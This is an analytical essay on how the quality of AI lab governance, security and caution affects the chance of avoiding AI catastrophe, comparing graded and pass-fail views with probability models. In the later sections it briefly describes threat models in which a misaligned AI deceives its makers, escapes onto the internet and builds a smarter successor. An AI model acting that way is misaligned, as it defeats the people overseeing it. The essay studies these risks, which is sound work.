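# Graded and pass-fail conceptions of organizational adequacy in AI safety

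## What organizational adequacy is, and the two ways of judging it

Organizational adequacy is how well the people in charge of an advanced AI project run it for safety. The term covers the project's security, chain of command, secrecy, motives, technical caution and resources. It belongs to a debate about catastrophe, which here means an irreversible disaster caused by advanced AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Survival means avoiding such a disaster. People in the debate disagree about how much it helps when a lab (a company or project developing AI at the frontier of capability) improves a great deal but still falls short.

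Security is the clearest case. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tightened its protection of the weights of Claude Opus 4. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights. The company also began to limit outbound traffic so that a thief moving so large a file would risk detection. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, not at a major government that made the theft a priority. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected to need a higher standard, one that would keep out state-level thieves, for models able to do AI research on their own.

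Other labs were no better placed. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organization RAND, set out five security levels, which run from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart (2025), in a talk titled *Security*, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing the second level and working towards the third. Later work does not suggest that the gap has closed. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a firm that sells security services to labs, write in *AI Security Priorities* that labs face threats from nation states that no company can meet alone. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the attacker at the fifth level as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.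 They hope to give labs the option of withstanding such an attacker by 2028 or 2029.

People who agree on every fact about the controls can still disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen. One view is that it clearly has, because criminal gangs and corporate spies now find it much harder to steal the weights, and even a government has to spend more to do it. Thiergart takes this view when she says that labs can make attacks "a lot more expensive" whether or not they reach the fifth level in time. The other view is that a government with a billion dollars to spend will pay the higher price, and that once it has the weights the outcome is the same as before. The two sides differ over how much of the total danger comes from the thieves whom the controls stop.

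### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the fullest account of adequacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it in November 2017 in reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. MIRI held the reply back for years because its staff never managed a rewrite they were happy with, and it came out, lightly edited, in May 2022. "Alignment" in the list below means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

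| Dimension | What the project needs | What counts as "adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Legal and practical control of the AI rests with people who can handle it | The whole board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the disks if the board tries to release the AI |
| Research closure | The project can keep its discoveries inside a trusted group | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it |
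| Operational security | Outsiders, intelligence agencies included, cannot get the code | A major government cannot steal it quietly without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders and staff credibly care about people now and about the long-run future | They hold an explicit long-run goal close to coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer), and put avoiding harm ahead of their own bright ideas |
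| Alignment mindset | Someone with technical control can invent deep new safety measures | That person leads the technical work with almost unlimited authority, and the team writes down its safety assumptions and keeps checking them |
| Resources | Computing power, talent and ideas sufficient for a lead of a year or more over less careful rivals | A lead of two years over anyone else |

All six dimensions have the levels "token", "improving" and "adequate". Command, security and resources also have "excellent", and only resources has a fifth level, "unrealistic", for a single worldwide project with no rivals and ten years or more to spare.

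On security, the token level means that strangers cannot wander through the building. At the improving level, as Yudkowsky puts it, "your little brother cannot steal the IP." The project encrypts its files, and staff in its closed part sign non-disclosure agreements. Adequate security is far stricter. All staff pass screening like that for government security clearances, the code runs in a server room disconnected from outside networks, and cleared guards stand in that room. Excellent security means military-grade protection. Yudkowsky doubts that a project could seek it without doing harm, since any organization able to supply that kind of force would probably fail on the criteria of command and commitment to the common good.

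The "adequate" level is less demanding than it may sound. A government that made an exceptional effort might still defeat it, whereas the fifth RAND level is supposed to withstand such an effort. The gap between "improving" and "adequate" is also very wide. A lab with 100 controls that stop organized criminals has done far more than keep out a little brother, but it is still only "improving" if a foreign intelligence service could quietly take the weights.

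Yudkowsky seems to have preferred a pass-fail judgment. The researcher had asked for "minimal, adequate, and good" performance on each dimension. Yudkowsky replied that he tends to divide things sharply into adequate and not adequate, but that he would try to answer in the spirit of the question. The grades are a concession to the person asking. Later he describes "improving", in passing, as another word for inadequate.

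### MIRI's definition

MIRI (2017) published a shorter version in a fundraising post that December. MIRI called a project "operationally adequate" if it had trustworthy command, strong operational security, research closure, a commitment to the common good, the resources it needed, and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. The project also had to give alignment work heavy priority and approach it with a "security mindset", which is roughly the habit of building things to hold up even when one's assumptions about them fail. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of these conditions, though it saw "various ways that projects could reach this threshold". In 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI commented under Yudkowsky's list that no project was anywhere near adequate on all of the dimensions.

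A project must meet every criterion in the definition to be adequate, so one that excels at everything except secrecy is not adequate. MIRI had worked backwards, assuming that things turn out well and asking how that most likely came about. Bensinger later clarified in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the resulting list described the most likely good future, not MIRI's own plan. MIRI adds in a footnote to its post that other, less likely paths to a good outcome still deserve some of the world's marginal resources.

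The claim that most good futures contain an adequate project does not imply that there is almost no hope without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity survives in 50 percent of possible futures, that 40 percent of futures contain an adequate project, and that 70 percent of the futures in which humanity survives contain one. Then humanity survives without an adequate project in 15 percent of all futures, out of the 60 percent that have none. MIRI's story would still be the best single explanation of survival, but a world without an adequate project would have a one-in-four chance of surviving.

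### The two conceptions

The pass-fail conception needs the stronger claim. To state it exactly, call the function that gives the probability of survival at each level of adequacy the success curve, and write it S(a), where a is the level of adequacy. Let a₀ be the level where labs are now and d an improvement that somebody could realistically bring about. The dispute is about the size of this difference:

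S(a₀ + d) − S(a₀)

On the pass-fail conception, catastrophe is nearly certain below some bar, b, so the probability of survival, S(a), is close to zero whenever adequacy, a, is less than b. Labs are well below the bar, so an improvement, d, that leaves them there (a₀ + d < b) barely changes the probability of survival. On the graded conception, the same improvement from labs' current level, a₀, raises that probability enough to be worth making, even if the improved lab would fail every test in Yudkowsky's table.

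Yudkowsky comes close to the pass-fail conception when he writes that a project must keep some of its ideas from the wider field to have a probability of success "significantly greater than zero". He is blunter in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where he says that even if the social situation were vastly improved, "everybody still dies". That remark concerns coordination across the field rather than how one lab is run, but it has the same structure, because a big improvement doesn't change the result.

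A pessimist can still hold the graded conception, for example by thinking that catastrophe is 90 percent likely and that better security would lower the chance to 87 percent. The two conceptions also don't cover every possibility. Improvements would achieve little if labs were already very well run, which is the opposite of the reason the pass-fail conception gives. Treating adequacy as a single number is a simplification too, since a lab can improve its security while its command gets worse.

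### Shape, position and use

People arguing about adequacy often conflate three separate questions: what shape the success curve has, where today's labs are on it, and whether a given standard describes risk or serves as a decision rule, which determines what a lab may do.

Adequacy need not be pass-fail just because humanity either survives or does not. The success curve plots a probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so the curve can rise gradually. Similarly, a person either has a heart attack this year or does not, but lowering blood pressure a little still lowers the chance of one a little.

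The opening case can be put into numbers, again invented. Suppose ten criminal groups are after a lab's weights, each with an independent 10 percent chance of getting them. The chance that nobody succeeds is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. New controls that shut out five of the groups raise it to about 59 percent, a gain of 24 percentage points. Now add one government that succeeds 95 percent of the time whatever the lab does. The chance of no theft is then about 1.7 percent before the new controls and 3.0 percent after, so the same controls buy little more than one point. Theft is a yes-or-no event in both versions. What cut the gain by a factor of twenty was a second threat that the improvement did not touch. (Theft is not yet catastrophe, of course, and how often the one leads to the other is a further dispute.)

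Yudkowsky labels projects adequate or not adequate, but these labels don't establish whether adequacy is graded or pass-fail either. In the same document he refers to a "logistic success curve", which rises smoothly, without a step.

A lab's position on the curve matters as much as the curve's shape. Two people can draw the same S-shaped curve and disagree completely about the worth of Anthropic's 100 controls, because one puts today's labs on the flat stretch at the bottom and the other puts them on the slope. The RAND levels help only partly, because they rank a lab by the attackers it can withstand. No security assessment measures how much the probability of survival changes between the second level and the third, or between the fourth and the fifth.

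Whether to use a standard is a different sort of question, because the answer is a choice rather than a fact about the world. Crash risk rises with every drink, but the law sets one limit for blood alcohol because police and drivers need a line they can apply. Similarly, someone who holds the graded conception can favour a strict threshold for labs without believing that risk jumps at that point. A scale can also exist without any rule attached. RAND has published five further levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, and calls that framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the fifth-level standard for weights, want labs to be able to switch to it within six months of choosing to, and leave the choice to the labs.

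Under Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy, which the company has since replaced, deployment would go ahead if an assessment found the required safeguards in place and a follow-up check ruled out the need for stricter ones. The security safeguards had to provide a high degree of protection against thieves who do not work for a state. A supporter of the graded conception can accept this rule as a reasonable threshold, but someone who thinks adequate security must stop governments will object that it lets the company proceed when the risk has hardly fallen.

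## How the chance of survival could depend on adequacy

Nobody has measured the success curve. There are several candidates, each based on assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen. Under most of them, the same improvement would greatly increase the chance of survival at one lab and barely change it at another.

### The step

The plainest version of the pass-fail conception is a step:

S(a) = 0 if a < b, and S(a) = 1 if a ≥ b

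Work that leaves a lab below the bar, b, does not raise the chance of survival, and a lab above the bar needs no more work. Little changes if the two chances are less extreme, say 1 percent below the bar and 95 percent above it.

The threshold for adequacy may also change as a developer's AI becomes more capable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer deploys AI safely if and only if the level of capability it can handle safely (its "safety range") is above the level it has developed or deployed so far (its "capability frontier"). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's safety range rises from 10 to 14 while its frontier rises from 12 to 17. Its safety range has improved by four points, but its shortfall has grown from two points to three. The paper uses the model to argue against racing, since faster development leaves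 less time for safety research at each level of capability.

Carlsmith's condition separates safe deployment from unsafe deployment. The pass-fail conception also requires that unsafe deployment nearly always end in catastrophe. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes to Yudkowsky and others a view that would supply this premise, namely that capabilities jump sharply when AGI arrives and humanity gets only one chance. If an AI goes from too weak to do lasting damage to too strong to stop, with no stage in between, a half-prepared lab never has a small disaster to learn from. Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about theft. He expects that for at least a year, anyone with the project's code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world, and he writes that a leak to the wider world during that time would "automatically" have this result.

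Even if he is right about what follows a leak, the chance of a leak still depends on how good the guards are, and two equally careful labs could have different luck. If luck plays any part, the chance of survival rises gradually with adequacy instead of jumping at a single point, so the literal step is best taken as an extreme case.

### The logistic curve

The curve that Yudkowsky himself refers to is smooth:

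S(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here b is the level of adequacy at which survival and catastrophe are equally likely. The odds of survival, which are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe, equal e^(a − b). Each extra unit of adequacy therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7, wherever the lab starts. The change in the probability of survival, P, does depend on where the lab starts. The slope of the curve is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is one half, about 0.01 when P is 1 percent, and about one in a million when P is one in a million.

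In November 2017 Yudkowsky illustrated the curve with a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company that makes "merchant drones", which will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The head of the project doesn't see why anyone should worry about people tricking the drones into giving away money. Amber asks a security expert, Coral, to advise him, and argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. Coral answers that hard work doesn't add percentage points like that. The odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, and tactful advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.0005 percent.

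Coral adds that a project with a 15 percent chance would be a different matter. The odds of such a project are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Multiplying them by five gives 0.88, a probability of about 47 percent. The same fivefold improvement raises the probability by 32 percentage points here, roughly 80,000 times as much as it did for the drone company. Repeated fivefold improvements from Coral's starting point give the following results.

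| Fivefold improvements so far | Odds, success to failure | Probability of success | Gain from the latest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | – |
| 1 | 1 to 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0004 points |
| 5 | 1 to 320 | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| 7 | 1 to 12.8 | 7% | 6 points |
| 8 | 1 to 2.6 | 28% | 21 points |
| 9 | 2 to 1 | 66% | 38 points |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 25 points |
| 11 | 49 to 1 | 98% | 7 points |

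A project in the first three rows could make one real improvement after another and see almost no return in probability. From down there the curve looks just like the flat part of a step. So a smooth curve acts as pass-fail near its floor and as graded in the middle, which makes the dispute largely one about position. (Whether the early improvements deserve credit for making the later ones possible is a question about how to value safety work.)

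If improvements at the floor barely change the chance of survival, lapses there barely change it either. Coral remarks that a competitor might frighten the company into rushing, which could cut its chances tenfold, "from 0.0% to 0.0%." Anyone who thinks that a lab's blunders make catastrophe noticeably more likely is therefore assuming that the lab is on the slope, where its adequacy does affect the chance of survival.

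Yudkowsky placed the labs of 2017 on the floor of the logistic success curve. He thought that if DeepMind, Google's AI lab, closed off its research, reached adequate security, acquired an alignment mindset and accepted trustworthy command over the closed group, then "we would start to leave the floor of the logistic success curve". These four very large changes would only bring the lab to the point where the curve begins to rise. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in *Success without dignity*. He sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities and research fields working on the problem hardly grow from here in size or influence. That puts humanity's chance well above one in a million already.

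Coral only asserts that success probabilities often follow a logistic curve, and her figure of a million to one is for a fictional company. The curve applies only if a given improvement multiplies a lab's odds of success by about the same factor wherever the lab starts. This is doubtful for a single safeguard. Requiring two people to authorize access to the weights may help a lot at a lab that screens its staff, but hardly at all at a lab where an outsider can easily get in through the network.

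### How the dimensions combine

Adequacy has six dimensions, so any success curve needs a rule for combining them. Yudkowsky gives one for mergers. If a project with "adequate" secrecy joins one whose secrecy is merely "improving", the combined project is "improving", because the closed group has become a silo inside an open organization. Similarly, if a well-screened team moves in with a team that has only signed non-disclosure agreements, the well-screened team now shares a building with unscreened people. Economists call this the weakest-link case. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes it from the case where reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. MIRI's definition of adequacy applies the weakest-link rule across dimensions.

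The weakest link is one of three simple rules that make different assumptions about how often separate failures happen together. Suppose survival requires all six dimensions to hold up, and let q₁ to q₆ be their respective chances of doing so.

| How the failures overlap | Chance that all six hold | Every q at 0.9 | Gain from raising one q to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely: whenever a stronger dimension fails, so do the weaker ones | The smallest q | 90% | 0 points |
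| By chance: the failures are independent | q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆ | 53% | 3 points |
| Never: no two failures occur in the same possible future | 1 − (sum of the six failure chances) | 40% | 5 points |

The weakest-link rule applies when a single cause, such as leaders who don't understand the danger, makes everything fail at once, or when an attacker looks for the easiest way in. Under this rule, a lab with a 20 percent chance on command and 60 percent on the other five dimensions gains nothing from better security, but gains 40 points by raising command to 60 percent. The rule therefore favours the pass-fail conception when a lab improves what it already does well, and the graded conception when it fixes its greatest weakness.

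Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models a firm's output as proportional to the product of its workers' skills. The title refers to the seals, one component among thousands, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker's skill is the expected share of a good's value that remains after that worker's task. Workers make mistakes independently, and a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. The value of improving one worker's skill is proportional to the product of everyone else's skills, so it is highest where colleagues are already good. Kremer uses this to explain why firms tend to put workers of similar skill together.

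A lab with six factors at 0.5 has a 1.6 percent chance of survival. Raising one of them to 0.9 lifts the chance to 2.8 percent, a gain of about 1.3 points. If the other five are already at 0.9, the same change raises survival from 30 percent to 53 percent, a gain of about 24 points. The formula has no threshold, but a lab that is poor at everything gains little from any single repair. The product therefore favours the pass-fail conception for a lab that is weak all round, and the graded conception for a lab with one or two faults left. Unlike the logistic curve, it doesn't flatten out at the top, and in this example the sixth repair raises survival more than any of the five before it.

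Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which is questionable because a lab with sensible leaders will tend to do well on most dimensions. This correlation raises the chance of survival above the product, towards the value of the lowest factor. With six factors at 0.5, survival could be anything from 1.6 percent, if they are independent, to 50 percent, if they all succeed or fail together. The product also treats every mistake as fatal. Kremer discusses a variant in which production runs in stages and workers can spot a defective item before they waste more effort on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. Similarly, a lab that finds a fault between training and release can scrap the model and start again, which makes its chance of survival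 higher than the product.

The sum favors the graded conception most, because each point of risk that a lab removes adds a full point to survival, however bad its other dimensions are. But the sum is exact only if the dangers never coincide, so that if theft would have caused the disaster, nothing else would have. This is hard to believe of a lab whose total risk is 90 percent, since such a lab would usually have several things wrong at once. When the risks are small, the product and the sum are practically the same. Six independent risks of 1 percent each total 5.9 percent under the product and 6 percent under the sum, and halving one of them removes 0.48 points under the product and 0.5 under the sum.

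### Plans with one path and plans with several

These rules all assume that one failed dimension is enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineers normally avoid such designs by building in backups, and *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends that AI companies do the same. The essay examines Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it describes as the best from any frontier company, and identifies eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. They include that capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps, that evaluators can bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and that an AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat. If each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the plan has a 43 percent chance of working.

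A disjunctive plan needs only one of its parts to work. The essay's example has three actions. X depends on condition A, Y works without A but depends on B, and Z works without either but depends on C. If the three conditions are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If three separate efforts each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent. Raising one of them to 30 percent increases the total by 16 points, to 43 percent. If all three had to succeed, the same improvement would raise the total only from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent. Backups work in the opposite way to Kremer's model, because an extra one is worth most when everything else is weak. Someone who is pessimistic about today's labs but believes there are several separate paths to survival has good reason to hold the graded conception.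 Google's plan includes some backup of this sort, with measures meant to keep the model from pursuing bad goals and separate measures meant to limit the harm if it pursues them anyway.

The disjunctive formula applies only if the paths are separate. Managers who ignore warnings can defeat a dozen safeguards at once, and the formula then greatly overestimates the chance of survival. People may also become less careful when they know that a backup exists. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable for this reason, as when an organization assigns two people to an operation that either could complete alone. In an invented example, a single reviewer who catches 90 percent of faults misses one in ten. If two reviewers rely on each other and each catches only 65 percent, together they miss about one in eight.

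### Many occasions

A lab can also run the same risk again and again. If there are N occasions on which catastrophe could happen, and each has an independent failure chance f, then

S = (1 − f)^N

Over 1,000 occasions, a 1 percent chance of failure on each leaves the chance of survival at about 0.004 percent, even though a lab that succeeded 99 percent of the time would look excellent on any single occasion. Cutting the failure chance tenfold, to 0.1 percent, raises survival to 37 percent, and cutting it tenfold again, to 0.01 percent, raises survival to 90 percent. An earlier cut from 10 percent to 1 percent would have achieved practically nothing. Over N occasions, survival becomes likely only once the failure chance on each falls below about one in N. This threshold works very much like a pass-fail bar, and it results from repetition alone.

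To survive Yudkowsky's dangerous year, a project must get through every day without anybody leaking the code or removing the safeguards. If the chance that somebody does so is 1 percent a day, the project has a 2.6 percent chance of getting through 365 days. At 0.1 percent a day, it has a 69 percent chance. A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* imagined alignment as a chain in which each AI aligns a more capable successor. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that twenty in a row would succeed is 36 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 82 percent.

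So repeated occasions favour the pass-fail conception for any lab whose chance of failure on each occasion is well above one in N, provided that the risk stays constant and one failure is final. Both conditions are open to doubt. If a lab learned enough from each occasion to halve the risk on the next, a lab that started with a 1 percent risk would face a total risk of only about 2 percent, however many occasions followed.

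Whether failures are recoverable matters even more. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a consultancy on fraud prevention, objected that banks live with steady losses from stolen card details. The reader argued that these losses are a tiny fraction of yearly costs, that banks can reimburse customers, and that the elaborate precautions security experts want may not be worth the money. When failures are recoverable, losses add up rather than multiply, so halving the failure rate halves the damage from any starting point. Coral concedes much of this in the dialogue. She thinks it sensible to fix bugs as they appear in software that destroys nothing important when it fails. She also asks whether the company could afford to refund everything in transit on a given day and whether somebody checks paper receipts daily, and the answer to both is no.

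### Several labs

If any one of several labs could cause the catastrophe, humanity survives only if every lab avoids it. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival is again a product, this time with one factor for each lab instead of each dimension. Suppose four labs each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and a fifth has a 20 percent chance. The overall chance of survival is then about 13 percent. Raising one of the first four labs to 99 percent adds 1.3 percentage points, while raising the fifth to 50 percent adds almost 20.

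*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a situation like this, with "the least cautious actor determining the outcome". The paper suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. If four powers each accepted an independent risk of 10 percent, the chance that none of them would lose control would be about 66 percent.

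Yudkowsky goes further in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, arguing that a handful of coordinated projects can do nothing to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". If he is right, even a fully adequate lab barely changes the outcome. This favours a pass-fail verdict on improvements at one lab, although the reason is another lab's carelessness, not the first lab's failure to meet a standard.

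The opposite holds if one lab can protect everybody. Yudkowsky wrote his list for a project that would use its lead and its AI to carry out some minimal act that "ensures nobody else will destroy the world shortly thereafter". The outcome would then depend on the best lab instead of the worst, a case that Varian calls the best shot. Improvements at the leading lab could help a great deal even if its rivals stayed reckless. This requires that such an act exist and that the leader stay ahead long enough to perform it safely.

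Labs also react to one another, so their chances are not independent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would harm winner and loser equally. It assumes that a racer's own choice does not change this shared harm. The harm therefore cancels out when a racer compares deploying with waiting, and even an enormous disaster deters nobody. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that each lab's speed adds to a common hazard and that the lab bears part of what it adds. The labs then have some reason to slow down, but too little. In an illustrative calibration, the period of AI takeoff lasts 18 months when three labs race and 69 months under a common rule on how much they devote to research.

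*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants turned to unsafe choices when they fell behind in a race. They were volunteers playing a simplified game, recruited largely in South Africa and Poland, so the result is only suggestive about the people who run labs. If it carries over, a lab that improves its resources and pulls ahead, as Yudkowsky's list recommends, could make its rivals more careless.

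Secrecy raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky counts it as part of adequacy because leaked ideas could let somebody else build a world-destroying AGI with a tenth of the labour. In Gan's model, however, openness slows the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, each would bear all the hazard its research adds, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. A more secretive lab therefore raises the chance of survival only if preventing leaks reduces the risk more than speeding up the race increases it.

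## The argument that labs are far below the bar

Even if the success curve has a flat bottom, improving a lab achieves little only if the lab is on the flat part and no realistic improvement would get it off. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have argued since 2017 that this is true of today's labs. Bensinger, explaining Yudkowsky's view, writes that a project has a substantial chance of success if it is adequate on all six dimensions, and a tiny chance if it falls short on any of them. The levels "token" and "improving" both mean that everyone dies. Bensinger adds that Yudkowsky may be unable to give meaningful probabilities that distinguish one failing project from another, though on this view those probabilities would all be very small.

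The argument has four premises:

1. If a sufficiently capable AI goes wrong, nobody will be able to correct the failure afterwards.
2. Outsiders cannot supply the necessary caution to a lab whose leaders lack it.
3. For a year or more, anyone who got hold of a lab's system could strip out its safeguards and destroy the world.
4. Existing labs are on the floor of the success curve.

### A failure that nobody can correct

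Yudkowsky argues for the first premise in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of 43 points. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) within six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. Researchers could find those ideas themselves if they had unlimited attempts. But he argues that a misaligned AI above some level of capability would kill everybody, so the first attempt at that level has to succeed. One of his examples of that level is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. He also thinks a careful lab cannot wait indefinitely, because he expects that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can.

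Labs can practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will carry over, because some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its makers, appear only in very capable AIs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares of MIRI compare the task to a space mission. In a review of the book, Adler gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because engineers could only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests. The crash cost more than $100 million, but a space agency can pay for another attempt.

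A lab that gets only one attempt could still succeed. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, succeeded in 1976. The lab's chance of success could be 5 percent or 60 percent, and better preparation might raise either figure. So the pass-fail conception also needs a claim about how hard the task is.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks that anybody who got the risk of killing everyone below near-certainty could probably get it under 5 percent with "only slightly more effort". On this view, the chance of survival stays nearly flat over most of the effort and then rises steeply, which is closer to a step than the logistic curve is. On the logistic curve, a project whose odds start at a million to one against needs nearly six fivefold improvements to reach a 1 percent chance of survival,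 and nearly five more to reach 95 percent. The second stretch would take about four-fifths as much work as the first, which is much more than "slightly more effort". Yudkowsky makes the remark in passing, about aligning an AI rather than running a lab, and gives no calculation for it.

Many alignment researchers expect AI to become dangerous gradually, and they reject the picture of a single decisive attempt. They expect plenty of early evidence of misalignment and, if alignment is hard, many smaller disasters before any system could destroy the world. A lab could learn from these, and each improvement in its oversight of models would help with the next generation. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger writes instead that AI able to do science is likely to vastly outperform human intelligence, either immediately or very quickly.

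*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* grants that the first true AGI might be weak enough to study safely, but gives three reasons why labs would probably waste the chance. General reasoning would at first influence the AGI's behaviour so little that researchers running experiments would mostly learn about the system's other parts. The system might also go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of one training run. And researchers might not realize they had an AGI. These reasons depend on the essay's theory that general intelligence is either present or absent.

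That theory is hard to test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's leaders and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. If they are right, AGI has arrived without the predicted leap beyond human control. A defender of the theory could answer that these systems are not yet general in the relevant sense, and the essay concedes that outsiders can hardly tell. Labs therefore have reason to prepare for a possible sudden jump, but the theory is too uncertain to support near-certainty of catastrophe.

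### Caution from outside

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral rejects Amber's suggestion that hiring an expert could make up for leaders' carelessness. Coral says a company building a new kind of secure operating system needs three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Coral compares relying on an adviser brought in by investors to building a house while touching the bricks only with tweezers, because the adviser has little political capital and must win an argument each time the company wants to do something convenient but unsafe.

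The adviser would also be asking for a lot of extra time. Coral thinks that making a new kind of system secure takes at least two extra years or 50 percent more development time, whichever is less. Builders cannot add security at the end, because every part that an attacker can reach, and every part connected to it, has to be robust. A leader who worries about competitors but not about the system itself will keep refusing to allow the extra time.

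Coral uses the Design Paradox of Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, to explain why it is hard to put a better person in charge. People with good taste in design can recognize it in others, but most chief executives lack it, so they can't tell whom to hire. On Coral's account, Apple had Steve Jobs by historical luck, while Samsung would end up with a man in a suit who was good at pretending to be Jobs. Similarly, a lab whose leaders don't understand the danger will hire somebody who talks well about "risk" and "safety". Yudkowsky calls alignment mindset "the real killer" among his six dimensions for this reason. He knew of no instructions that would let a project weak in it improve without depending on particular people. In 2017 he thought that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, and he put only one other person, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the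 same class.

A commenter on the dialogue objected that Coral treats security mindset as something a person either has or lacks. In a computer security class the commenter had recently taken, the exam scores formed a single hump, not the two separate groups one would expect if the ability were all-or-nothing. The commenter guessed that ordinary and extraordinary caution lie on a continuum, and that people can learn much of it.

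The scores are weak evidence about labs. An exam on known flaws in known systems does not measure the ability to foresee new ones, and even if skill varies continuously, few people may reach the level required. The commenter's stories about two former employers are more useful. One company suffered a major data breach and hired expensive consultants to check its code, but it set up no security team and skipped a basic step that would have stopped the same flaw from recurring. At the other, attackers got in because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the safe version, which a simple search of the code would have caught. Both stories suggest that easy improvements are available, as the graded conception would lead one to expect. The first also supports Coral's view, since a company with money, expert advice and a recent breach still didn't change its habits.

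Coral herself suggests a way around the Design Paradox. Amber could back a rival project if Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, vouches for its leader. Amber would need to know whom to ask, but would not have to judge the leader's skill. Hospital managers who are not surgeons hire good surgeons in a similar way, by relying on qualifications and track records. This is harder in AI alignment because nobody has a track record of aligning a superintelligence.

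Some people inside the labs already want more caution. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the workers, including senior executives, had signed a petition asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. A lab with worried executives is better placed than the drone company, whose head is sceptical of such worries. Still, Yudkowsky's "adequate" level requires a worried person to have almost unlimited authority over the technical work, and people with that authority would have less need to petition a government.

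### Why companies find it hard to stop

Even leaders who understand the danger have to get a whole company to act on it. Arnold (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, examines a common plan in which a lab uses weak AI to help align stronger AI, increases the power step by step, and pauses if the next step would be too dangerous. Arnold sets the technical doubts aside and asks what the company must be like for the plan to work. Stopping must be a real possibility at every step, and everyone with power, including engineers who could take their knowledge elsewhere, must see being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. Arnold writes that a team without this property is in effect planning to "build AGI and cause a catastrophic outcome."

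Companies are likely to fall short for several reasons. Employees who don't believe in the risk work around the procedures, especially if earlier procedures were mostly for show. The signs of danger are subtle, and acknowledging them would mean giving up a major plan. A manager who stops a project has to find other work for its staff, or they will worry about their jobs and press to continue. Researchers who disagree with a pause can move to a less careful company and continue their work there.

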